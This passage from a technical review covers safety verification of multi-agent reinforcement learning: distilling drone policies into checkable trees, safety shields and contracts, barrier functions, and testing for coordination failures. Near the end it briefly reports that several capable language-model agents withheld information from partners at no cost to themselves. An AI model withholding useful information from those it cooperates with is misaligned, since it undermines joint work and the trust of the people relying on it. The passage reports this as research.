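where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and E V(s′) the average value of the next state. The maximum is over the first vehicle's strategies and the minimum over the second's, so V is what the first vehicle can guarantee against the worst possible opponent.

The algorithm works only for two opposing sides that can both see the full state, and it requires an exact description of which inputs the network puts in each class. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) defines these games for any number of players, but there were still no general algorithms for games with hidden information when Yan and colleagues wrote. Their method also produces a new strategy rather than verifying one that an agent has already learned.

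### Replacing the networks with decision trees

When the joint model is too large, a developer can simplify it before checking it. A simplification is safest if all its errors make the system look more dangerous than it is. El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*, study robots that collect flags in a building with security cameras. Their model has about 15,000 states with one robot and 820 million with three. To shrink it, they replace exact positions with rooms, and single moves with journeys between rooms. At one doorway, the chance that a camera catches a robot is 6%, 12% or 18%, depending on how the robot passes through. For safety checks, the simplified model always uses 18%.

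Farooq and Iqbal simplify the policies instead. Their drones have to capture three stationary targets on the 20-by-20 grid. At each step, a drone stays still or moves in one of four directions, and sends one of 128 message codes to drones within eight cells. The researchers train a decision tree to imitate each drone's network, a process called distillation, and then check the trees. Earlier methods had distilled policies for verification, first for one agent and later for several.

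The first stage is to choose the trees' inputs. A tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so it handles the distance between two drones poorly unless that distance is supplied as an input. With only the 14 numbers in a drone's raw observation, the trees picked the same action as the networks 78.2% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal designed 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of different messages received. Features about position raised this fidelity to 89.4%, features about messages to 94.7%, and features about the task to 97.9%.

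The trees were trained on 100,000 decisions from 1,000 runs, and each has about 1,800 yes-or-no questions. Their fidelity for five drones is 97.9%, measured on 20,000 separate decisions, and it falls to 96.8% for seven.

In the third stage, a program translates the trees into PRISM's modelling language, which requires whole numbers. For example, "the distance is at most 3.5" becomes "the squared distance is at most 12". The translation also adds randomness, because the trees do not match the networks perfectly. If 94% of the test decisions that reach a leaf agree with its action, the model takes that action with 94% probability and otherwise picks a different one at random.

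In the last stage, PRISM checks the drones two at a time. Any collision involves two drones, so

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide),

summed over all pairs. This is the union bound. It holds even if the collisions are related, because a run in which two pairs collide simply counts twice. There are 10 pairs in a team of five and 21 in a team of seven. Each pair's model has about 160,000 reachable states. The other drones still affect how a pair behaves, so the model replaces them with average behaviour estimated from another 1,000 simulated runs.

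For five drones, the trees met 16 of the 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The calculated collision probability was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The team failed a performance requirement because its probability of capturing all three targets within 200 steps was 43.8%, below the required 50%. It failed another because the drones did not specialise enough in different roles. The whole check took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

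How the drones communicate made a large difference to verification. Farooq and Iqbal also tested two training methods in which drones exchange lists of continuous numbers. Those teams were almost as good at the task, but fidelity fell to about 85%, and verification took roughly three hours. A developer who knows that a team will need verification therefore has a reason to give it a fixed vocabulary.

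### How much the drone result proves

The drones fly with the original networks rather than the trees that PRISM checked. To see whether PRISM's results also hold for the networks, Farooq and Iqbal ran them in 10,000 simulated episodes and compared the results for six of the requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Trees | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Any drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
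| Drones always keep their minimum separation | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Team captures at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Drones make a coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Team captures all targets within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

Farooq and Iqbal describe the safety differences as within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own figures all six are larger than the margin of error, so the trees do behave differently from the networks. The trees do slightly worse on every requirement, which is reassuring because it means they understate the networks' safety. But this result comes from one set of drones, and nothing in the method ensures that the trees will understate safety in other cases.

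A general guarantee would need a bound on how far the networks can depart from the trees. Imagine running a network and its tree side by side, from the same start and with the same random events. Until they first choose different actions, the two runs are identical. The network can therefore have a collision that the tree avoids only if they disagree at least once. If they disagree at a fraction ε of steps on average, the probability of any disagreement in H steps is at most H·ε. This gives the transfer bound

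p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H·ε.

Here H is 200 and ε is 0.021, so H·ε is 4.2. No probability can exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. The bound is even weaker for the team, because they measure fidelity per drone and a disagreement between any of the five drones' trees and its network could cause a collision. This raises the term to 21. Only 7% of the disagreements happen within two cells of another drone, but counting just those still gives about 1.5, which is also above 1. Proving the 1% limit this way would require each tree to match its network in about 99.9993% of decisions.

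The evidence that agents controlled by the networks rarely collide therefore comes from the simulation, which did not need the trees. The trees add a policy people can inspect and a model they can recheck with different starting positions.

The calculation for pairs also has a weakness, because the union bound is correct only if the probability for each pair is correct, and those probabilities depend on the estimated behaviour of the other drones. Farooq and Iqbal put the worst-case error at 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 21 × 0.08 = 1.68 points for seven drones. This error alone exceeds the 1% limit, and adding the calculated collision probability of 0.41% brings the total to 2.09%, although they write that the total stays well below the limit.

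The figure of 0.08 is doubtful in any case. It comes from repeating the analysis with half of the calibration runs, and elsewhere in the paper it is the resulting change in the whole team's collision probability. If it does apply to the whole team, multiplying it by 21 overstates the error. But a single repetition with less data cannot establish a worst case, so the true error could be larger.

Bigger teams have a different problem, because the union bound grows with the number of pairs. Ten drones make 45 pairs, and at 0.03% per pair the bound is 1.35%. Farooq and Iqbal describe this as approaching the limit, but it is over the limit, as is the 1.08% bound for nine drones. They attribute the problem to the union bound being conservative. However, if the 45 pairs collided independently, the true probability would be 1.34%, almost the same. A more precise formula would help only if collisions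 tended to happen in the same runs. Otherwise, a team of ten needs a lower collision probability per pair than a team of five to meet the same limit.

### Possible repairs

Farooq and Iqbal propose two improvements but have tried neither. The first would replace each estimated probability with an interval. If a drone turned left in 9 of 87 similar situations, the model would allow a range of probabilities around 10%, and PRISM would use whichever values in the ranges make a collision most likely. They expect this to raise the collision bound for five drones from 0.3% to about 0.8%, still under the limit, and to take two to three times as long.

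That estimate looks optimistic because it assumes intervals 0.03 to 0.05 wide, based on a typical 87 samples per situation. With that many samples, the proposed 99% interval is at least 0.059 wide, even for an action that the drone never took. The model also distinguishes 44 situations that occurred in the calibration runs. With one independent 99% interval for each, the chance that all 44 are correct is only 64%, so the intervals would have to be even wider to give 99% confidence overall. More calibration runs would solve both problems, but they would not close the gap between trees and networks unless the intervals also covered the networks' own choices in every situation.

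The second proposal is to use assume-guarantee contracts. For example, a contract might guarantee that a drone sends an "avoid" message with at least 90% probability whenever another drone is within three cells. Checks on a pair of drones would then rely on this guarantee instead of on average behaviour.

An operator that permits only 10,000 starting arrangements of drones and targets can simply run the team from each one. Movement on the grid is deterministic, so if each network always takes its highest-scoring action, each arrangement leads to exactly one run. This would give an exact result for the networks themselves on this grid, without trees or a union bound. It would not be feasible if five drones could start anywhere on the grid, because they would have about 10¹³ possible starting positions. The runs also would not show how well the grid represents real drones, which drift in the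 wind and do not move in whole cells.

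## Blocking unsafe actions while agents learn and act

A proof about a trained team does not cover the agents' trial and error during training, and it no longer applies once training resumes. A shield avoids both problems because it controls actions instead of checking policies. It sits between the agents and their environment and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a violation of the safety specification. The mask on the Nashville speed signs is a simple shield. Most shields have to predict further ahead, because an action that is harmless in itself can still make an accident unavoidable.

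### How to build a shield

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, illustrate the construction with two robots in a corridor of six cells. Each robot can move left, move right or stay, and the two must never share a cell or swap cells. There are four steps:

1. Translate the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that follows the run step by step and enters a "bad" state as soon as a violation occurs.
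2. Model the environment, but only as far as the specification requires. For collisions, the distance between the robots is enough.
3. Pair every state of the environment with every state of the automaton, and discard the pairs in which the automaton is in a bad state. Then discard every pair from which no joint action is sure to lead to a remaining pair, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. In each remaining pair, allow exactly those joint actions that are sure to lead to another remaining pair.

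In symbols, W₀ is the set of pairs without a violation, and each round computes

Wₖ₊₁ = {x in Wₖ : for some joint action **a**, Post(x, **a**) ⊆ Wₖ}.

Post(x, **a**) contains every state that **a** could lead to from x, however unlikely. The model is finite, so the rounds eventually end, and the remaining set is the winning region W.

In the corridor, the repetition in step 3 removes nothing, because both robots can always stay where they are. It matters when robots have momentum. For example, a robot heading for a wall might raise its speed by one, lower it by one or keep it at each step, then move as many cells as its new speed. With no free cells ahead and a speed of 2, every choice leads to a crash, so the first round discards this state. With two free cells and a speed of 3, the robot can avoid an immediate crash only by braking to 2 and moving two cells. That leads to the state just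 discarded, so the second round discards this state too. With three free cells and a speed of 2, the shield blocks acceleration, although the crash would not happen until the next step.

W is an invariant, so a system that starts in W and takes only allowed actions never leaves it. This holds for any policies, rewards or learning algorithm, including an untrained network that acts at random. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that every policy is safe under a shield.

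*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer et al., 2024) describes two ways to attach a shield to a learning agent, called pre-shielding and post-shielding. A pre-shield removes unsafe options before the agent chooses, so the learning algorithm must work with a restricted list of actions. A post-shield lets the agent choose, then replaces the choice if it is unsafe. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues use a post-shield that changes as few agents' actions as possible. It also penalizes each agent whose action it changed, so that the agent learns to avoid such actions.

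If no action is completely safe, a shield can use probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* defines the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows actions with a risk below a chosen threshold or, if there are none, the least risky ones. But a threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. The paper's sample configuration has a threshold of 5% and looks 15 steps ahead. An agent that took an action with a 5% chance of an immediate crash at each of 15 steps would crash in 54% of runs, even though the shield allowed every action.

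### Why separate shields lose safe behaviour

A central shield has to know every agent's intended action before any of them acts, which requires instant communication. The computation needed to build it also grows exponentially with the number of agents, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not build one for more than two agents on their grid maps. Giving each agent its own shield avoids these problems but can block safe behaviour. In a game from Adalat and colleagues, two agents must never both choose 1. If the shields ensure this by barring agent 1 from choosing 1, they also block the safe outcome in which agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0, even when that outcome gives the team its highest reward.

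| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 0** | safe | safe |
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | safe, highest reward | unsafe |

A central shield can allow all three safe pairs. Separate shields cannot, because each gives its own agent a list of allowed actions, and the agents may then combine their choices in any way. The allowed pairs always form a rectangle in the table, and the three safe pairs do not. Some safe behaviour has to go, and how much depends on the method:

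- **Worst-case masks**, which allow only actions that are safe against any teammate, leave only (0,0).
- **A factorised shield** keeps one rectangle in which every pair is safe. If agent 1 may play 0 or 1 and agent 2 only 0, the team keeps (0,0) and (1,0). The opposite choice keeps (0,0) and (0,1) and loses the best pair. Both rectangles have two pairs, so their size gives no reason to prefer the better one.
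- **A promise** settles the choice. If agent 2 promises always to play 0, agent 1 can safely play 1, and the team recovers (1,0). It gives up (0,1), which it did not need.

### From regional shields to contracts

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divide the map into blocks, which measure three by three cells in the grid tests, and give each block a "factored" shield that monitors the robots inside it. A robot can cross into the next block only if both shields allow it, and otherwise stays where it is. On four maps with two robots, a learning method averaged 0.2 to 0.9 collisions in evaluation without a shield, and none with either a central shield or factored shields. In two further tests with four agents, too many for a central shield, unshielded training led to about 207 and 14,419 collisions over 20,000 episodes, while training with factored shields led to none.

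The effect on reward varied. On one map, the average reward was 30 without a shield, 74 with a central shield and 38 with regional shields. The regional result was lower partly because robots lost time switching between blocks. Robots in the same block still need instant communication, and the method saves little when many robots gather in one block.

*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes the need for communication. Its algorithm takes a finished central shield and picks one safe joint action for each situation. It then tries adding other actions for each agent in turn, keeping an action only if every resulting combination is safe. Each agent must also be able to work out the shield's next state without knowing what the others did. In the two-by-two case, starting from (0,0), the algorithm keeps (1,0) if it tries agent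 1's actions first but excludes it if it tries agent 2's first. In effect, it gives one agent priority without considering which choice would earn the team more reward.

With two agents and five actions each, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the separate shields allowed 22.07. The central figure is so close to 25 that most situations in the average must involve little conflict, so the average is a poor measure of the loss where the agents meet. Both types of shield prevented all collisions. Melcer and colleagues found no consistent difference in reward, though on one map with random starting positions the separate shields scored 73.1 and the central shield 78.1, with standard errors of 1.7 and 0.4.

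This method still starts from a central shield. Brorholt and colleagues avoid that by building each agent's shield separately, in a fixed order, so that each can rely on the guarantees of earlier ones. Their main example is a line of ten cars in which nine agents each follow the car in front. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. No car in the middle can guarantee this alone, because the car behind might hit it and leave it unable to move. The shields are therefore built from the back of the line. The last car's shield guarantees that it won't hit the car ahead, without assuming anything about the other cars. The next car's shield uses that guarantee to provide its own, and so on up the line.

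For three cars and a maximum gap of only 50 metres, a central shield took 78 minutes to compute, while the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the maximum gap at the full 200 metres, the researchers stopped computing the central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. One separate shield for the full requirement took 6.5 seconds to compute, and all nine agents could use a copy of it.

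The shields sometimes reduce performance. The shielded cars scored 26,435, where a lower score means smaller gaps. The best policy from MAPPO, a standard learning method without a shield, scored 16,854, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. In a simulated chemical plant with ten production units, the shielded agents did better, scoring 172 against 291, where lower is again better. An ordered chain has two weaknesses. People have to find the promises, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art", and some promises have no natural order. For example, if two robots carry a beam and each can keep its end up only while the other does, neither can promise first.

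### Certifying promises together

Adalat and colleagues certify all the promises at once. They translate each agent's promise into an automaton and add these automata to the environment model. They then repeat the elimination procedure with a stricter test, which keeps a state only if each agent has a non-empty list of actions such that every combination of listed actions, one per agent, leads to remaining states. A contract passes if its promises together imply the team's safety requirement and the starting state survives the elimination. Induction makes the circular promises sound, as with the nine intersections, because both ends of the beam are up at the start and every allowed combination of actions keeps them up.

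Another of their examples has two "holders" and a "runner". Each holder keeps a door open by standing on a plate, and the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. A mask that is safe against any behaviour by the holders never lets the runner through a door. If both holders promise to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the mask can let the runner through.

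A program searches for such contracts before training by testing combinations of short formulas. For a line of cars, it considered 12,001 combinations and certified 22. For a task in which agents collect food together, it considered 4,097 and certified 390. During training, a multi-armed bandit, which is a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, selects one of the certified contracts for every five or ten episodes. After trying each contract once, it picks the one with the highest value of

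μ + β √(log(1 + N) / n),

where μ is the contract's average recent reward, n is how often the bandit has recently used it, and N is the total for all contracts. The second term favours contracts with little recent data, and β sets its weight. Because every option has already passed the safety check, a poor choice costs reward but not safety.

The evaluation covers six simulated tasks and 15 algorithms: eight without shields, five with ordinary shields and two with contracts. For safety, Adalat and colleagues rely on their proof that no run under a certified contract can violate the requirement. They report reward as learning curves averaged over three training runs. In three tasks (trains on a single track, food collection and the line of cars), ordinary separate shields were possible, but agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields and came close to the level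 of a central shielded controller. In the other three (a warehouse, a routing puzzle and the doors), contracts could enforce the requirement even though no ordinary separate shield could.

These tasks are small, with two or three learning agents each, and they test the promises better than they test the bandit. For the doors, the program certified only one contract, so the bandit had nothing to choose from. In every task, at most two of the certified contracts were stricter than the safety requirement itself.

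### When agents see only part of the state

Most of these methods assume that every agent knows the shield's current state. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) points out that earlier multi-agent shields required all agents to observe the same information, which most real tasks do not allow.

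In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) give each agent a local shield with memory. The local shield tracks every state of the global shield that is consistent with what the agent has observed so far, and allows only actions that are acceptable in all of those states. Memory can help even an agent that sees nothing. For example, two blind robots can pass each other safely if both follow a fixed schedule and count the steps.

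Yang and Yoshida tested this on a four-by-four grid with nine obstacles, which leaves seven free cells. The robots chose at random among their allowed actions. In the table, "sight" is how many cells away a robot can see, and "shield failure" means the shield found no action that was sure to be safe.

| Robots | Shield | Sight | Collision | Shield failure | All reach their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
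| 2 | none | – | 72.7% | – | 27.3% |
| 2 | cautious | 2 | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| 2 | permissive | 2 | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 2 | permissive | 0 | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | permissive | 2 | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |
| 3 | permissive | 1 | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

The zeros in the collision column need to be read together with the failures, because a real robot still has to do something when its shield has no safe action available. With three robots that see one cell ahead, this happens in about two runs in five. The cautious shield never fails, but it is safe in the same way as the drone that never takes off. It often holds the robots in place, so they rarely arrive.

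### Barrier functions for continuous motion

Robots and vehicles move continuously, and a fine grid of positions and speeds quickly becomes too large for the elimination procedure. A barrier function replaces the list of safe states with a formula. It assigns each state x a number h(x) that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. *A Scalable Decentralized Event-Triggered Topology-Switching Protocol for Verifiable Safe Control* (2026) gives the usual condition,

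dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The value of h may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it.

Suppose a robot can set its speed instantly and h is its distance from a wall. With α(h) = 0.5h, it may approach at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away and up to 1 metre per second from 2 metres away. A car needs room to brake, so its barrier must include the braking distance: h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance, v the speed and b the strongest braking. For the braking car in the previous section, h reaches zero at the stopping distance of 25 metres, where only full braking is allowed.

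Two robots moving towards each other have to share the limit on how fast the gap between them may close. If they are 4 metres apart and the gap may close at 2 metres per second, each could keep its approach speed to at most 1 metre per second. This is a contract in continuous form. At every moment, a controller typically looks for the command closest to the policy's choice that satisfies the condition for every pair of robots. *Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) notes two difficulties. The number of conditions grows with the size of the team, and limits on acceleration or steering can make it impossible to satisfy them all at once.

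Learned barriers scale better. A neural network computes h for each robot from the positions and movements of its neighbours, and a second network learns to choose commands that satisfy the condition. The same networks work for teams of any size because each robot needs data only from its neighbours. *GCBF+* (2024) reports that, in simulations, this approach outperformed leading reinforcement learning methods by up to 40% with up to 1,024 agents, and the best hand-written barrier by up to 20% with up to 256 agents.

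These figures are test results and don't prove that the robots are safe. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) proves that robots stay safe if h meets the condition and their commands respect it. But training only reduces violations of the condition in sampled states, and the network may still violate it elsewhere. For small networks, the methods for bounding a network's outputs could prove that the condition also holds outside the sampled states. Learned barriers can also bring robots to a standstill. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) leaves obstacles out of its scalability tests because GCBF+ is known to deadlock around them.

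Kim and colleagues, writing in October 2026, study teams of different robots. Their network receives position, speed and how much each robot can change its velocity in each direction within a short time. This information matters because a robot that can move sideways can dodge when a car-like one cannot. In one test, five robots crossed a workspace 3.8 metres square with three obstacles. One robot could only drive forwards, and the training had not included that type. The robots reached their goals safely with the new method, but collided with methods that identify robots by type. This is a single case, so it cannot establish a collision rate.

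### What the guarantee depends on

A shield's reliability depends on the accuracy of its model. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of the models for their 2022 experiments, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones. In the six-cell corridor, for example, if a robot that chooses "right" always moves right in the model, the shield lets one robot follow directly behind another. If the robot in front has reached the last cell and cannot move, the other runs into it. The shield also relies on correct information about the current state, so a frozen sensor can make it fail even if the model is perfect. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis learn the shield itself for cases where nobody has supplied a model or a specification. That removes the work of writing a model, but the shield's reliability then depends on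 what it has learned.

A shield also needs a safe action to be available. Its safety proof assumes that the system starts in the winning region, the set of states from which the shield can always keep it safe. The proof therefore does not apply if an operator switches the shield on when a crash is already unavoidable. A developer has to check that every permitted starting state is in this region and decide what the agent should do if the shield fails. Stopping is a natural choice for a warehouse robot but can be dangerous for a car on a motorway.

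Finally, the agents need their shields in operation as well as in training. An agent trained behind a pre-shield has never experienced the accidents that the shield prevented, so its policy may be unsafe without it. The proof by Adalat and colleagues also requires all agents to use the same contract for a whole episode. In the two-by-two case, suppose the team switches from "agent 2 always plays 0" to "agent 1 always plays 0", and agent 1 misses the message. Agent 1 then follows the old contract and agent 2 follows the new one, so neither is required to play 0 and both may play 1.

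A broken promise has the same effect. If agent 1 plays 1 because agent 2 promised to play 0, a fault in agent 2 can cause the accident. Contracts therefore lack the protection against faulty teammates that worst-case masks provide.

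## Testing for failures of coordination

Tests run the trained networks directly, so they need neither simplified copies of the policies nor the accurate formal model that a shield depends on. But they cover only the runs that someone tries. This section covers tests without an attacker, where any failure comes from what the agents have learned. The next section covers tests in which an attacker interferes with the team.

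### What counts as a failure

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a test case as a starting state, such as the positions of all the robots and obstacles. To run it, the tester lets the trained team act from that state for one episode and adds up the reward. A coordination failure occurs when the agents' choices do not fit together, even though each agent takes the action it estimates to be best. In the doorway collision, for example, each robot has learned to expect an empty doorway, so both enter.

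Coordination failures are hard to detect automatically, so testers use simpler criteria. To judge a team's robustness, Gross and colleagues count a run as failed if its reward is more than two standard deviations below the team's mean. By this criterion, their trained teams fail in 0% to 5.6% of runs. But the threshold depends on the team's own mean, so a team that does badly every time will have hardly any runs counted as failures.

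To compare test methods, they instead count a run as failed if its reward is in the lowest 5% of rewards from random testing of that team. Random testing then has a failure rate of about 5% for every team, which makes the comparison fair, but this rate does not measure how safe a team is.

A tester can also watch for an unsafe event, such as a collision. This criterion concerns safety directly, but someone has to list the events, and a yes-or-no result does not show how close the other runs came to one. Low reward is a poor substitute for checking for unsafe events directly. In a task where two agents sharing one network had to spread out over two landmarks, collisions occurred in 22.1% of the low-reward runs and 15.9% of the others. Only one run in twenty counted as low-reward, so the low-reward test missed about 93% of the runs with a collision.

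Team reward also hides how the agents divide the work. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for runs in which the agents' individual rewards x₁ … x_N are uneven, as measured by Jain's fairness index,

(Σ xᵢ)² / (N · Σ xᵢ²),

which ranges from 1/N to 1 when all rewards have the same sign. Suppose three robots chase a target and each loses reward for its distance from it. Rewards of −30, −30 and −30 give an index of 1. Rewards of −10, −10 and −70 add up to the same total but give 0.53, because one robot lagged behind. With equal test budgets, FairTest found on average 221% more uneven runs than the best of the four methods it was compared with.

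None of these criteria shows whether the agents failed to cooperate or were not good enough at the task. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) separated the two causes by automating one side of the communication between language-model agents that had not trained together. Several capable models withheld information that they could have shared without any disadvantage to themselves. Testers could similarly replace one of a group of trained agents with a scripted partner known to play well.

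### Searching for bad starting states

Random testing runs the system from randomly chosen starting states. If failures are rare, most of these runs are uninformative, so search-based testing uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. In Gross and colleagues' genetic search, each candidate is a list of starting positions. The search runs 200 random candidates, mixes the positions of the two with the lowest team reward to make a new generation, changes some positions slightly and repeats.

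Searching for starting positions that lead to low reward works only if those positions affect the result. Here the search controls only some of the starting state, and the environment draws the rest at random for every run. The positions explain 7% of the variation in reward in the two-agent landmark task, and only 0.4% in a game with a knight, a wizard and zombies. A candidate's low reward may therefore be due to chance.

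Running episodes is also expensive. Gross and colleagues' method, DisQ (short for "disagreeing Q-values"), uses the agents' own expectations to decide which episodes to run. A Q-value is an agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if it takes a certain action now. DisQ has three steps:

1. Give each agent i its observation of the candidate starting state s, and take the highest Q-value among its actions, Qᵢᵐᵃˣ(s). This is the best result the agent expects.
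2. Add up the differences between all pairs of agents: D(s) = Σ |Qᵢᵐᵃˣ(s) − Qⱼᵐᵃˣ(s)|.
3. Run the episode only if D(s) exceeds a threshold λ. Otherwise, discard the candidate and generate another.

The tester sets λ by running 25 ordinary episodes and taking the 90th percentile of D over their starting states. This is meant to select about one candidate in ten, but with so few episodes the actual share usually falls between 4% and 25%.

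Agents with a shared reward should predict about the same total reward. If one predicts 100 and another predicts 20, at least one is wrong about what the team will do. However, agents that see different parts of the environment can reasonably predict different totals, so a large difference suggests a coordination failure but doesn't prove one.

### How well DisQ works

Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four environments:

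- Simple Spread: two to six agents spread out over as many landmarks without colliding.
- Speaker Listener: one agent sends messages to guide another to the right landmark.
- Coin Collector: two agents collect coins on a grid.
- Knight Wizard Zombies: a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight.

They trained each team in two ways. In centralised training, all agents share one network, but each acts on its own observation. In decentralised training, each agent has its own network. Each method had a budget of 1,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment 25 times. The table shows the percentage of executed runs that failed for some of the 16 configurations.

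| Environment (agents) | Networks | Random | Random + DisQ | Genetic | Genetic + DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener (2) | separate | 5.0 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 22.7 |
| Speaker Listener (2) | shared | 5.0 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 18.2 |
| Simple Spread (2) | separate | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.0 | 20.3 |
| Simple Spread (3) | shared | 5.0 | 3.4 | 20.7 | 5.9 |
| Coin Collector (2) | separate | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
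| Knight Wizard Zombies (2) | shared | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

DisQ did best in Speaker Listener with separate networks, where genetic search with DisQ lowered the average reward by 57% compared with random testing, and more than one run in five failed. Gross and colleagues conclude that DisQ improves both random and genetic testing in most configurations. Their failure rates support this for random testing, which DisQ improved in 12 of 16 configurations, but not for genetic search, which it improved in only eight.

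DisQ also finds fewer failures in total, because it discards most candidates and each discarded candidate still uses part of the budget. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, genetic search found 2,691 failures in 25,000 runs, and genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 in 4,444. DisQ is therefore most useful when running an episode takes a lot of computation and generating a starting state takes little.

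A simpler filter that checks only for low reward estimates might work as well as DisQ. In one example that Gross and colleagues examine, both agents' reward estimates were about −95, far below that team's average reward of about −35, and the run scored −107. The simpler filter would have selected this starting state too, but Gross and colleagues did not compare DisQ with such a filter.

DisQ depends on three assumptions. Each agent must have its own estimate of the value of its actions, which rules out common methods such as MAPPO, whose agents usually share one value estimate. The tester must be able to read these estimates, so DisQ cannot test another company's agents if only their actions are visible. Finally, the starting state must affect the outcome, which it hardly does in the zombie game. The estimates also need to be reasonably accurate. For partly trained teams with a shared network,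 adding DisQ to random testing sometimes roughly halved the failure rate.

DisQ checks only the starting state, so it misses disagreements that arise later. In Simple Spread with two agents and separate networks, 22% of failed runs had a large difference at the start, 60% developed one only later and 18% never had one. Checking D(s) throughout a run would catch more of these failures, but the tester would have to run every episode. It would also raise many false alarms, since 38% of successful runs exceeded the threshold at some point. With a shared network, later differences were about as common in successful runs as in failed ones.

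### What a clean test record proves

Search can show that failures exist, but estimating how often they occur requires runs from randomly drawn starting states. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, derives a simple rule for the case where no run fails. If each run fails with probability p, then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

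p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n independent test runs without a coordination failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Ten thousand runs without a failure give a bound of 0.03%, and a bound of one in a million requires three million. A fast simulator can complete that many, but real robots that need a minute per run would take almost six years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

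The rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as the textbook *Statistics for Business* notes. Suppose a tester runs each of 100 starting states 100 times, and neither the policies nor the simulator involve any randomness. Every repeat of a starting state produces the same run, so only 100 of the 10,000 runs are distinct, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. The millions of decisions made by the Nashville speed signs are also far from independent, because successive decisions respond to the same traffic.

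A limit on the failure rate estimated from test runs also becomes invalid if the system starts from different states in deployment. For example, an operator might test drones from random positions but launch them from one pad. If 2% of 10,000 failure-free runs began with drones side by side, only about 200 runs are relevant to launches from the pad. Those runs support an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate there, assuming that the close starts in the test resemble those on the pad.

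Repeated testing can let an unsafe team pass by chance. A team that fails in 0.03% of runs has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 runs without a failure. If a developer retrains the team after each failed test and every new version is equally unsafe, the chance that at least one of 20 versions passes is 64%. A test without failures is therefore much weaker evidence of safety if the developer does not report the earlier attempts.

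### Partners the agents never trained with

A team can pass all these tests and still fail as soon as one member is replaced. Self-play tests agents with the partners they trained with, while cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) describes zero-shot coordination as a problem in which independently trained agents must work together without communicating or adapting to each other beforehand. In the closely related problem of ad hoc teamwork, one agent has to cooperate with competent teammates whose behaviour it does not know in advance.

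*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents coordinate with partners they didn't train with, using a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks must agree on one of three salads without talking, and each salad needs one ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen. Agents were trained together in nine separate runs. They succeeded in 100% of episodes with their training partners, but in only 18.75% with partners from other runs.

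Part of this drop occurred because different runs learned to make different salads. If the nine runs had split evenly over the three recipes, only a quarter of the mixed pairs would have been trying to make the same salad. But pairs that had learned the same recipe also often failed, which suggests that the agents had learned to rely on private signals. *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern in teams of four. Mixing agents from different training runs clearly hurt teams that had invented their own way of communicating, but hardly affected teams that did not communicate.

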